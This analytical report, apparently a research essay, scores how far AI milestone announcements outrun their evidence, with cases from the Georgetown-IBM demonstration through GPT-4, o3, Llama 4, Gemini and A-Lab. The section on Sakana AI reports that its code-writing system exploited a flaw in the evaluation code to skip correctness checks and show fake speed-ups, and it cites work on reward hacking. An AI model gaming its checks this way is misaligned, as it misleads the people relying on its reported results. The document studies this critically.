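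Some of these scores are debatable. A rater might take "open for decades" to mean that experts had tried and failed, and also give the post a 3 for comparison, which would count the same words twice. Raters could follow a written rule to score each phrase only on the dimension it bears on most directly, and a second rater's scores would show whether the rule worked.

Weil's remark about progress on eleven other problems is a separate claim. Bubeck and colleagues list ten problems for which GPT-5 found partial results in the existing literature, plus one where it helped correct a misprint in the problem statement. The evidence for novelty again scores 0. If raters read "made progress" as claiming a new but minor result, the gap is 2.

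Sellke's claim held, but the later verdict on the ten "previously unsolved" problems is "failed" as of 20 November 2025. It rests on a paper released that day by Bubeck and colleagues, including Weil, which describes the ten solutions as previously published.

The correction could itself lead readers to underestimate GPT-5. The solution to problem 1043 was in a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper. A published review had overlooked it, and most of the underlying work was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found the solution, translated the proofs and explained them. For problem 848, it contributed a new idea that, combined with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site, let Sawhney and Sellke solve the problem. That result would score 2 or 3 for novelty and only 1 for autonomy.

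Verdicts on novelty should be dated because old solutions keep turning up. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that at one stage they counted nine new solutions the agent had found by itself. Further literature searches and consultation with outside experts reduced the count to five, and they describe their novelty labels as an upper bound. Aletheia also solved problem 397, which dated from 1980, and a combination of two other AI systems later solved it too. Someone then noticed that the problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school mathematics team.

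Problem 397 also shows a weakness in the top level of the novelty scale. A problem can stay open for decades because nobody has seriously tried it. Terence Tao started a public wiki of AI results on Erdős problems, where he warns that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, The Decoder reported. Raters could reserve a 3 for problems like those Bloom chose for Epoch AI's benchmark, where a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

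### Sampling before the outcome is known

The Erdős episode is a convenient example because it became a scandal, but that is also why it can't be used to estimate how often announcements are inflated. Suppose that companies make 1,000 milestone announcements and 200 of them are inflated, a true rate of 20%. Inflated claims are more likely to cause a public row, so say that 28% of them do, compared with 3% of accurate ones.

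| | All announcements | Famous controversies |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 200 | 56 |
| Not inflated | 800 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 |
| Share inflated | 20% | 70% |

A researcher who collected only the controversies would conclude that 70% of announcements were inflated. Collecting more controversies wouldn't correct the error. Even with all 80, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 79%, which is fairly narrow but far from the true share. A researcher who started from companies' own lists of achievements would probably underestimate the share.

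To avoid this, a study has to list the announcements before anyone looks at how they turned out. The researchers would choose a period and a set of companies, universities and governments, and collect every milestone claim from their press releases, blogs and official accounts. They would need to save copies on the day of publication, because posts like Weil's disappear. If the list were too long to code in full, they could draw a random sample, as Türkoğlu did with 40 of 64 eligible reports.

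Two people should then score each claim independently without knowing the outcome, because someone who knows that a claim collapsed will more easily find exaggeration in its wording. One pair could score the evidence and another the announcement, with company and model names removed, while a different group worked out the later verdicts. Raters will still recognise the most famous cases, so the researchers should mark those and repeat the analysis without them. They can measure agreement between raters with weighted kappa, which suits this scale because it treats 0 against 3 as a worse disagreement than 2 against 3.

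The results need confidence intervals. If 40 of 200 sampled announcements were inflated, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 26%. If 4 of 20 were inflated, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would be roughly 8% to 42%. Even these intervals are too narrow if many of the claims come from the same few launches, a problem the Cardiff team also faced with news stories. In Türkoğlu's sample, for example, 3 of the 27 novelty claims from 2025 (11%) had a properly controlled test. Nine of the other 24 came from a single report, on the model LongCat-Flash, and without it the share would have been 3 of 18 (17%).

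### Can language models do the scoring?

Hand coding is slow, and Wright (2022), like Yu and colleagues, tried to automate it. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, he trained language models to detect exaggeration in health press releases. He argued that ordinary fact-checking, which sorts claims into true and false, misses the subtle changes that are common in science reporting. In his view, software should first match passages that report the same finding and then measure how the information changes between them.

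*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to machine-learning research. It extracted more than 10,000 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 conference papers and used language models to score each from 0 to 1 for how far it went beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper. Two doctoral-level raters checked 30 claims, and agreement between the automatic and human scores was 0.62 on a measure similar to kappa. That is good enough to flag announcements for a closer look, but 30 claims are too few to show that the scores can replace human ones. Scoring AI announcements would also be harder, because in this study the claim and its evidence were always in the same document.

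Türkoğlu's study comes closest to what an AI study would need. Two language models from rival companies read every report and had to supply a word-for-word quotation for each value they recorded. A script then checked whether each quotation appeared in the text. For claims that both models found, their ratings of the supporting tests agreed with a kappa of 0.67. The models agreed much less on which claims to list. Both listed 51, but another 53 appeared on only one model's list, and a third model, rather than a person, settled those cases. People should therefore probably list the claims, even if software helps to score them.

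The judge's instructions also matter. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, the judge model receives a sheet of results and must label each claim as, for example, supported, overstated or contradicted, and cite the item it relied on. This could be adapted to gap scoring with few changes. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025), the judge instead compares two abstracts of the same paper and picks the one that overclaims more. It would very likely pick Weil's post over Sellke's as the one that overclaims more. But it compares only the wording, so it would also mark an accurate description of a real breakthrough as overclaiming more than a timid one.

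Two further problems are specific to AI announcements. Many of the most capable AI judges come from the companies whose claims they would be scoring, so a study should use models from several developers and check a sample by hand. A model trained after October 2025 may well have been trained on coverage of Weil's deleted post, so it can't be relied on to score that post without knowing the outcome.

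Public ledgers of AI claims don't yet fill the gap. Claimer, a website that scores claims for attribution (whether the company made them) and veracity, has an AI page with 17 entries, none of which has more than two pieces of evidence. Several aren't about AI capabilities, including one about a SpaceX splashdown. The percentage scores are also hard to interpret. The claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 gets 82% for veracity, although it can only be true or false.

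Tao's wiki is far more careful, separating problems that AI solved with little human involvement from collaborations and literature searches. These distinctions correspond roughly to the autonomy and novelty dimensions. By the end of June 2026, the wiki listed 57 problems under standalone AI work, 116 under collaboration and 77 under literature search. *From Solvers to Research* cautions that the categories overlap, that they mix complete solutions with partial and incorrect ones, and that nobody recorded how many problems AI systems had attempted. The wiki also counts problems rather than announcements. Measuring the rate of inflation would require a ledger of every announcement from a fixed set of developers, including those that nobody disputed.

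## By what steps does a real result become an inflated claim?

Each of the six cases below began with something a system really did, and shows how the claim about it became inflated. A ledger of announcements would show only how often developers inflate their claims. All six cases became controversies, so they can't show how common each kind of inflation is.

| Step | Announcement | After checking | Gap |
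|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering comparison group | GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam | 68th among July candidates, 48th among those who passed | Comparison 1 |
| Special test conditions | OpenAI's o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath | The released o3 solved about 10% | 0 |
| Best of many tries | A version of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, placing second | The released version placed 32nd | Readiness 1 |
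| Faulty scorer | Sakana AI's system made code 10 to 100 times faster | Probably 1.1 to 2 times faster | Scope 1 |
| Edited demonstration | Gemini discussed live video aloud | Gemini answered typed prompts about still images | Autonomy 1, readiness 1 |
| Stretched meaning of "new" | A-Lab made 41 novel materials | Its authors confirm 36 materials, and no longer call them new to science | Novelty 1 |

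No gap is larger than 1, even where checking reduced a claimed hundredfold speed-up to a doubling at best. The scale captures differences in kind, such as between matching experts and surpassing them, better than differences in size.

### A flattering comparison group

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, a US licensing test for lawyers, and GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, so the top 10% figure must have come from another source.

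Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of GPT-4's reported percentile. OpenAI's technical report explained how the company calculated percentiles for most other exams, but not for this one. The closest he found was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam, which cited a chart "from a recent exam administration". A chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam would fit, since it puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

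But most February candidates are people who failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile on the latest July chart Martínez could find.

He then estimated how GPT-4 compared with narrower groups. He took official national data, assumed that scores follow a bell curve, and calculated the share of the curve below GPT-4's score. For qualified lawyers, he used only the part of the curve above the pass mark.

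| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

(One of the paper's own tables gives 45th instead of 48th for the whole exam among those who passed.) Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the researchers had graded the essays. They rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

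Both sides' percentiles can be correct for the group they describe, but the February group poorly represents "test takers" in general, and OpenAI had called its percentiles conservative. The July chart already existed in 2023, so raters can count it as evidence available when OpenAI made its claim. If bar candidates count as experts, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 surpassed them (3) when the evidence supported a rough match (2). A rater who classed law graduates as ordinary people would score both the claim and the evidence 1 and miss this difference.

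GPT-4 was still a huge advance. The draft paper put its predecessor below the 10th percentile on the same kind of chart.

### Test conditions the public does not get

OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, months before its release, and reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, unpublished mathematics problems collected by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI had reported less than 2% for models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April.

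Chance can't explain a difference that large. If each run had used 200 questions, the 95% margins of error would have been about 6 points around the 25% and 4 points around the 10%. Other things had changed between the two tests:

- **The model.** Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and real-world use, Candid.Technology reported. OpenAI also confirmed to ARC Prize, which had tested the preview on its own puzzles, that the released model was different.
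- **The questions.** Epoch AI used an updated version of FrontierMath.
- **The computing power.** Models like o3 can spend more or less computation on each question. On ARC Prize's puzzles, the preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% once the foundation lifted the limits. OpenAI may have used a similarly generous setting for FrontierMath.

We can't tell from the two scores alone how much each change mattered. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) saw the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks, and noted that newer OpenAI models had already overtaken o3. Even the lower score was about five times earlier models' scores.

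OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath, a fact that became widely known only after the o3 demonstration. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and has the problems and solutions for all but 50 that Epoch held back. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Comparing o3's scores on the 50 withheld questions with its scores on the rest would be a fairer way to check whether access gave it an advantage.

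OpenAI tested a preview and described it as one, so the readiness gap on the day of the announcement was 0. The preview's 25% result is rated "unresolved" because Epoch AI later tested a different model. But anyone who attributed the 25% to the product released in April would have created a readiness gap of 1.

### Picking the best of many tries

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of the contests between them, ignoring ties, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

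When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, in a post that the software developer Willison reproduced on his blog. The score put that version second on the LMArena leaderboard, but Meta had released a different version for download. LMArena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then ranked the downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

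Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also privately tested 27 versions on the main ranking in the weeks before the launch, or 43 including a separate ranking for image tasks. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the highest score can improve its result by luck alone.

Suppose that 27 variants are equally good, and that each measured score differs from the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Some scores will be too high and others too low, but the highest of the 27 is almost certain to be too high. Its expected excess is

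excess = σ × m(N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and m(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. For 2 variants m is 0.56, for 10 it is 1.54, for 27 it is 2.00 and for 50 it is 2.25. The best of 27 variants should therefore score about 10 × 2.00 = 20 points too high. Nearly doubling the number of variants from 27 to 50 adds only 2.5 points, whereas doubling the measurement error doubles the whole excess.

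An error of 10 points is realistic for a newly tested model. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of roughly 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10. Four other models ranked between the copies. Arena's operators replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it picks the higher score.

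The two sides disagree far more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported in one passage that testing 10 simulated variants raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. They can't both be right, since more tries should raise the best score further. The operators replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

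By the formula above, a gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies an error of about 5 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies a spread of 65 points. A spread of 65 is far too large to be measurement error, so most of it would have to come from real differences in quality between the variants. A company that finds and releases its best variant has therefore earned most of the higher score. In another test from the same paper, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and that 38-point gap probably reflects both luck and a real difference in quality.

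The operators are also right that luck fades as people cast new votes. If the winner of the 27 starts out 20 points too high and then collects as many new votes as it already had, its combined score should be only about 10 points too high. The operators promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, they would label its model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release. This deals with luck in the published score, but not with versions built to please voters. Before that reply, the operators had emphasised that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. That disappointed Willison, because a company could still submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

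Private testing may also help companies by giving them more of the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When the share of data from the site rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on the live ranking. They also denied favouring large companies, and said their rules for private tests had been public since March 2024. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since the operators run the ranking and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models in it.

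None of this shows how much luck contributed to the 1417, because Meta's other scores are not public. The scheme also can't be used to score a rank against rival systems, since its comparison dimension covers only comparisons with people. It can be used to score the gap in readiness. Meta used the 1417 to describe a model available to users (2 for readiness), but the score belonged to a version that the public could try only on a test site (1).

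### A scorer that could be fooled

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another.

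The headline speed-up of 10 to 100 times described the extremes. Their paper also gave a median speed-up of 1.34 times across 250 tasks, so on at least half of the tasks the system made the code no more than about a third faster.

Outsiders couldn't reproduce those extreme speed-ups, and the company soon admitted that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The exploit let some programs avoid the check on whether their answers were correct, so they could run very fast without producing the right answer. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that the true gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times as fast.

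The benchmark itself, KernelBench, had separate flaws. In some tasks the output barely changed with the input, and others included steps that a program could skip without affecting the result. The evaluation group METR had judged about 40 of the tasks problematic. The company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports results from a newer version of the system on 200 tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times with the flawed tasks included and 1.49 times without them. The paper also shows programs that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark that tests each program on varied inputs.

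Researchers still use Sakana AI's original collection of about 30,000 programs, but with more care. For each problem it compared, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest program marked correct and, if that program gamed the test, rejected it and tried the next fastest. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls such gaming a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly revise code to raise a score.

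The faulty scorer adds nothing to the gap score if nobody at the company knew about it. The scope gap is 1 because the headline applied the results of particular operations to this kind of work in general. The later verdict on "10 to 100 times" is "failed".

### An edited demonstration

Google's December 2023 video of its new Gemini model got 1.6 million views on YouTube within days. In the video, a person appears to talk to Gemini while drawing, handling objects and performing a magic trick, and Gemini appears to watch and reply aloud in real time.

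BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* explains that Google's staff had shown Gemini still images and typed their prompts. In the video, Gemini works out what a rubber duck is made of after the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak, but in the actual test, the staff gave it a picture and a written note that the duck squeaked. For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, they told it where the ball started and supplied images representing the swaps.

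The largest change concerned the game "guess the country". Google's staff wrote the rules into the prompt, along with examples of a right and a wrong answer, but Gemini seems to invent the game when the person lays down a world map and asks for an idea. Gemini did produce the clues and could tell from still images where the person was pointing.

Google disclosed much of this on the day, noting in the video's description that it had shortened the responses and explaining the method in a blog post. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, later called the video "completely real" because the prompts and responses were genuine. But she was defending the individual answers, and the criticism was about the live conversation viewers thought they were seeing. The Decoder (2023) acknowledged that Gemini had the underlying abilities, though in its view GPT-4 had already shown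 similar ones.

The video has no before-and-after number, but the scheme can still score it. For autonomy, viewers saw the system complete tasks that people set (2), but the staff had supplied important parts of the solutions (1). For readiness, the "hands-on" format suggested a system that users could talk to repeatedly (1), but the evidence was a staged demonstration (0). A rater who scored the blog post instead would find no gap on either dimension, so a study needs a rule about which version counts as the announcement, and the sensible choice is the one that most people saw.

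### New to whom?

In his post about the Erdős problems, Weil confused "listed as open" with "unsolved". A similar ambiguity affected a paper in *Nature* in November 2023. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. Software proposed the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software analyzed the products using X-ray diffraction, a method for inferring a crystal's structure from how it scatters X-rays.

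In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined these compounds and two more that the team had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

Much of the dispute concerns disorder in crystals. The databases that supplied A-Lab's targets give every element its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two elements can share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in some mixed salts. Such a disordered crystal may be a known substance with the same ingredients as the "new" one. Diffraction often can't distinguish the two, especially when the elements scatter X-rays similarly. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted materials. They also thought the software had misidentified many products,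 some of which looked more like mixtures of known compounds.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, at first defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, VentureBeat reported. More than two years after the paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in which they wrote that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

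The researchers had also reanalysed the X-ray data by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. Of 40 reported successes, the researchers confirmed 36 and found 4 inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) therefore reports 36 successes out of 57, or 63%. The one-sentence summary printed with the article still gives the figure as 41 novel compounds out of 58.

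Even after the correction, the two groups disagree about what the results show. The A-Lab team counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, but Leeman and colleagues argue that the disordered version is often the known material. So A-Lab may have made most of what it set out to make without discovering anything. The groups also disagree about whether the products were identified correctly. The A-Lab team says that in all 36 cases the X-ray data fit satisfactorily only if the target is present.

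Chemists reading *Nature* would take "novel" to mean new to science, a claim that scores 2 if the materials are minor discoveries. The evidence supports a score of 1, which is for known or possibly known results worked out afresh. Comparing the press release with the paper would not have revealed this gap, because the same claim appears in both.

### Do developers' scores still differ from independent ones?

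Developers can choose a flattering rival model for comparison, much as the bar exam case involved a flattering choice of people. In his 2024 essay, Chan wrote that when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus that March, it compared the model with GPT-4's scores from a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which scored higher than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both. Chan didn't think the comparison was unreasonable, and in his own experience Claude 3 was slightly better.

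When OpenAI launched GPT-4o two months later, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using prompts that made the model reason step by step. It compared this with rival models' scores from tests without such prompts. Under those conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but not that the rivals' scores came from a different one. The launch post also left out four of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used.

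An average score can also hide a weakness. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU, compared with 65% for a version of GPT-3.5, but it was substantially worse at coding and mathematics.

The cases from 2025 involved larger differences. Epoch AI's score for o3 was less than half of OpenAI's, and several outside testers found that Llama 4 did much worse elsewhere than its LMArena rank suggested, The Decoder reported. Even on LMArena, the experimental version of Llama 4 fell from second to fifth when the site adjusted for the style of its answers.

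Evidence from GPT-6 Astra's 2026 launch suggests that test conditions are the main cause of inflated claims, because ARC Prize's own two scores for the model differed greatly depending on the harness. OpenAI's figure for Artificial Analysis's general index nearly matched the firm's own, but the agreement means less if OpenAI copied that figure.

Developers' scores still differ from independent ones in some prominent cases, mostly because the two sides tested different versions or used different settings. Three launches from two companies are too few to establish the typical difference. A study could choose launches in advance and compare each developer's score with one from an outside tester, such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis or a government institute. The tester would need to repeat the developer's exact test to check whether the score was right, and also test the released model with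 ordinary settings to check whether the score was useful to buyers.

### Error or intent?

The same gap score can come from a mistake, a careless choice or an attempt to mislead. Chan pointed out in 2024 that exaggeration need not be deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. Companies also update models without announcing it, so rivals have difficulty picking a fair comparison.

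Sakana AI's case looks most like an error. The company's software found the loophole, and the company said so within days and published a stricter test. The A-Lab team describes its use of "novel" as a misunderstanding. That is plausible given how the team's software defined its targets, but experienced chemists should have foreseen how others would read the word. OpenAI did not document the bar exam percentile, so the reason for that inflated claim is unknown.

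Google clearly edited still images and typed prompts into a spoken conversation on purpose. It is less clear whether the company meant to deceive anyone, because it published its method the same day.

Accounts of Meta's Llama 4 scores conflict. According to Neowin, a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated them. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was well placed to hear about it, but he was also leaving to start his own company and openly criticising Meta. His account fits the public record on one point, since the version Meta entered on LMArena was not the one it released.

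Teams tend to check disappointing results more carefully than flattering ones, so errors that make a system look better are more likely to be published, even when nobody intends to mislead. If Sakana AI's system had appeared to make code 100 times slower, its engineers would have looked for a bug before publishing.

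## How well did famous milestone claims from 1954 to 2021 hold up?

Outsiders have had much longer to check older claims than recent ones. The table below applies the scheme to twelve older claims, from a translation demonstration in 1954 to a chip design method in 2021. All twelve are famous, and some are included because they succeeded, so the share that held up can't be used to estimate how often milestone claims hold up in general.

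| Claim | Evidence on the day | Announcement | Largest gap | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM translation, 1954 | About 60 prepared sentences, 250 dictionary entries, six rules | Feasibility of electronic translation "definitely established" | Scope 2 | Held, but through other methods (2025) |
| Perceptron, 1958 | A simulation learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right | A machine that could recognise its surroundings without human training | Scope 2 | Failed (1969) |
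| Deep Blue, 1997 | Beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | A computer had beaten the world chess champion in a match | 0 | Held (1997) |
| IBM Watson, from 2011 | Beat two quiz champions; no trial with cancer patients | Ready to help doctors choose cancer treatments | Readiness 2 | Quiz win held (2011); cancer care failed (2022) |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 10 of 30 judges took it for a person after five minutes | First program to pass the Turing test | Comparison 1 | Failed (2014) |
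| AlphaGo, 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | A program had beaten one of the world's best Go players | 0 | Held (2016) |
| Microsoft speech recognition, 2016 | 5.9% of words wrong on a set of recorded phone calls, the same as professional transcribers | Human parity in conversational speech | Scope 1 | Held in a narrower form (2017) |
| CheXNet, 2017 | Scored higher than the average of four radiologists on 420 X-rays | Better than radiologists at detecting pneumonia on X-rays | Scope 1 | Held in a narrower form (2018) |
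| SQuAD, 2018 | 82.4% of answers exactly right, against 82.3% for people | Machines had beaten people at reading comprehension | Scope 1 | Held in a narrower form (2018) |
| Chinese-English translation, 2018 | No significant difference from professional translators on isolated news sentences | As accurate as a human | Scope 1 | Held in a narrower form (2018) |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Median score of 92 out of 100 on unpublished protein structures | A solution to the protein-folding problem | Scope 1 | Held for single protein chains (2021) |
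| Google's chip layouts, 2021 | Layouts for parts of Google's own chips | As good as or better than human layouts on all key measures | Scope 1 | Unresolved (November 2025) |

The perceptron, an early learning machine funded by the US Navy, is best remembered for the Navy's expectation that it would one day walk, talk and be conscious. That was a forecast, so the table leaves it out.

### Georgetown-IBM: 250 words and six rules

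On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reported more than sixty translated sentences and "an unqualified success".

The program relied on numbered tags that linguists at Georgetown University had attached to the 250 words in its dictionary. For example, Russian puts the words for "major general" in the opposite order, so the linguists gave *gyeneral* the tag 21 and *mayor* the tag 110. If a 21 came before a 110, the computer printed the two words in reverse. The other rules were for choosing between two meanings, leaving out a word or adding one.

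Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said his team considered it "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible. He thought translating scientific and technical writing in general might take as many as a hundred rules. He predicted that computers might well be translating important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three years".

Hutchins later reconstructed the sentences and the program in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "starch is produced out of potatoes". The program could have translated more sentences of that kind if the linguists had added words to the dictionary. But they had written the entries for the sentences on politics, law and other general subjects specifically for the demonstration. No sentence contained a negative, a question or a subordinate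 clause. The rules used only neighbouring words and chose between at most two translations. Newspapers preferred to quote the general sentences, which were the worst guide to how the program would handle new text.

The demonstration helped Georgetown get research money from the Central Intelligence Agency. Researchers on the new project examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. In January 1957, when Dostert's three years were up, four groups at Georgetown were still trying competing methods.

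The evidence scores 0 for scope because it covered only prepared sentences, and the claim that electronic translation was feasible scores 2. The press release also included more careful statements from Dostert, which were not inflated. He said nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, and he compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first short flights at Kitty Hawk. Most of the inflation was in the forecast, which treated the remaining work as a matter of adding words and rules.

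### Watson: from a quiz to a clinic

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Millions of people watched, the opponents were playing for money, and nobody has seriously disputed the result.

IBM then promoted Watson for medicine, especially for cancer. In 2013 it announced a commercial product for advising on cancer treatment, developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The same year, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston presented Watson as part of its campaign to end cancer.

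Winning *Jeopardy!* was little evidence that Watson could recommend cancer treatments. A *Jeopardy!* clue is a sentence or two of clean text with one accepted answer, and IBM could train Watson on many thousands of old clues. Watson could also stay silent when it was unsure. A cancer patient's record may contain years of notes, scans and test results, and often nobody knows which treatment would have worked best, so IBM had no comparable set of correct answers to train on. The health news site STAT found that Sloan Kettering's doctors had trained the product largely on invented patients and their own treatment preferences. Internal IBM documents that STAT obtained in 2018 described some of the product's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect.

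Published studies of Watson mostly counted how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. High agreement is weak evidence of benefit, because a system that only repeats the doctors' own decisions doesn't help their patients. Low agreement is hard to interpret because hospitals in different countries use different drugs and guidelines. No trial showed that patients did better when their doctors used Watson.

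MD Anderson had spent about $62 million on its project before shelving it, according to a University of Texas System audit. The auditors examined contracts and spending and said they were not judging the technology. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

For readiness, a commercial product scores 2 and the evidence about cancer patients scores 0. The quiz was excellent evidence for a different claim.

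### How translation parity came apart

In March 2018 Microsoft announced a system that its researchers believed was the first to translate sentences of Chinese news into English as well as a person could. The company named the test set and warned that translation was not a solved problem. It was less careful in a post on its Translator blog, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), which described a system with "the same accuracy as a human from Chinese to English".

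The underlying paper was more careful than either. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) asked bilingual crowd workers to rate isolated sentences from 0 to 100. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations, and said their result might not extend to other subjects or languages.

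A definition like this makes parity easier to reach in a small study. If raters preferred the human translation in 58 of 100 comparisons, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the machine would be "at parity". In a study several times larger, the same 58% would be significant, and the machine would not be at parity.

Microsoft released its data, and two groups of researchers retested the translations. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators and used only articles that journalists had written in Chinese. The translators compared the human and machine versions side by side, either one sentence at a time or as whole articles, and judged which version conveyed the meaning better.

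| What the translators saw | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference for single sentences could easily be due to chance, which agrees with Microsoft's result. For whole articles, the preference for the human version was statistically significant. When other translators judged only the quality of the English, they preferred the human version for both single sentences and whole articles.

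Raters needed to see whole articles to notice inconsistent translations, because Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car".

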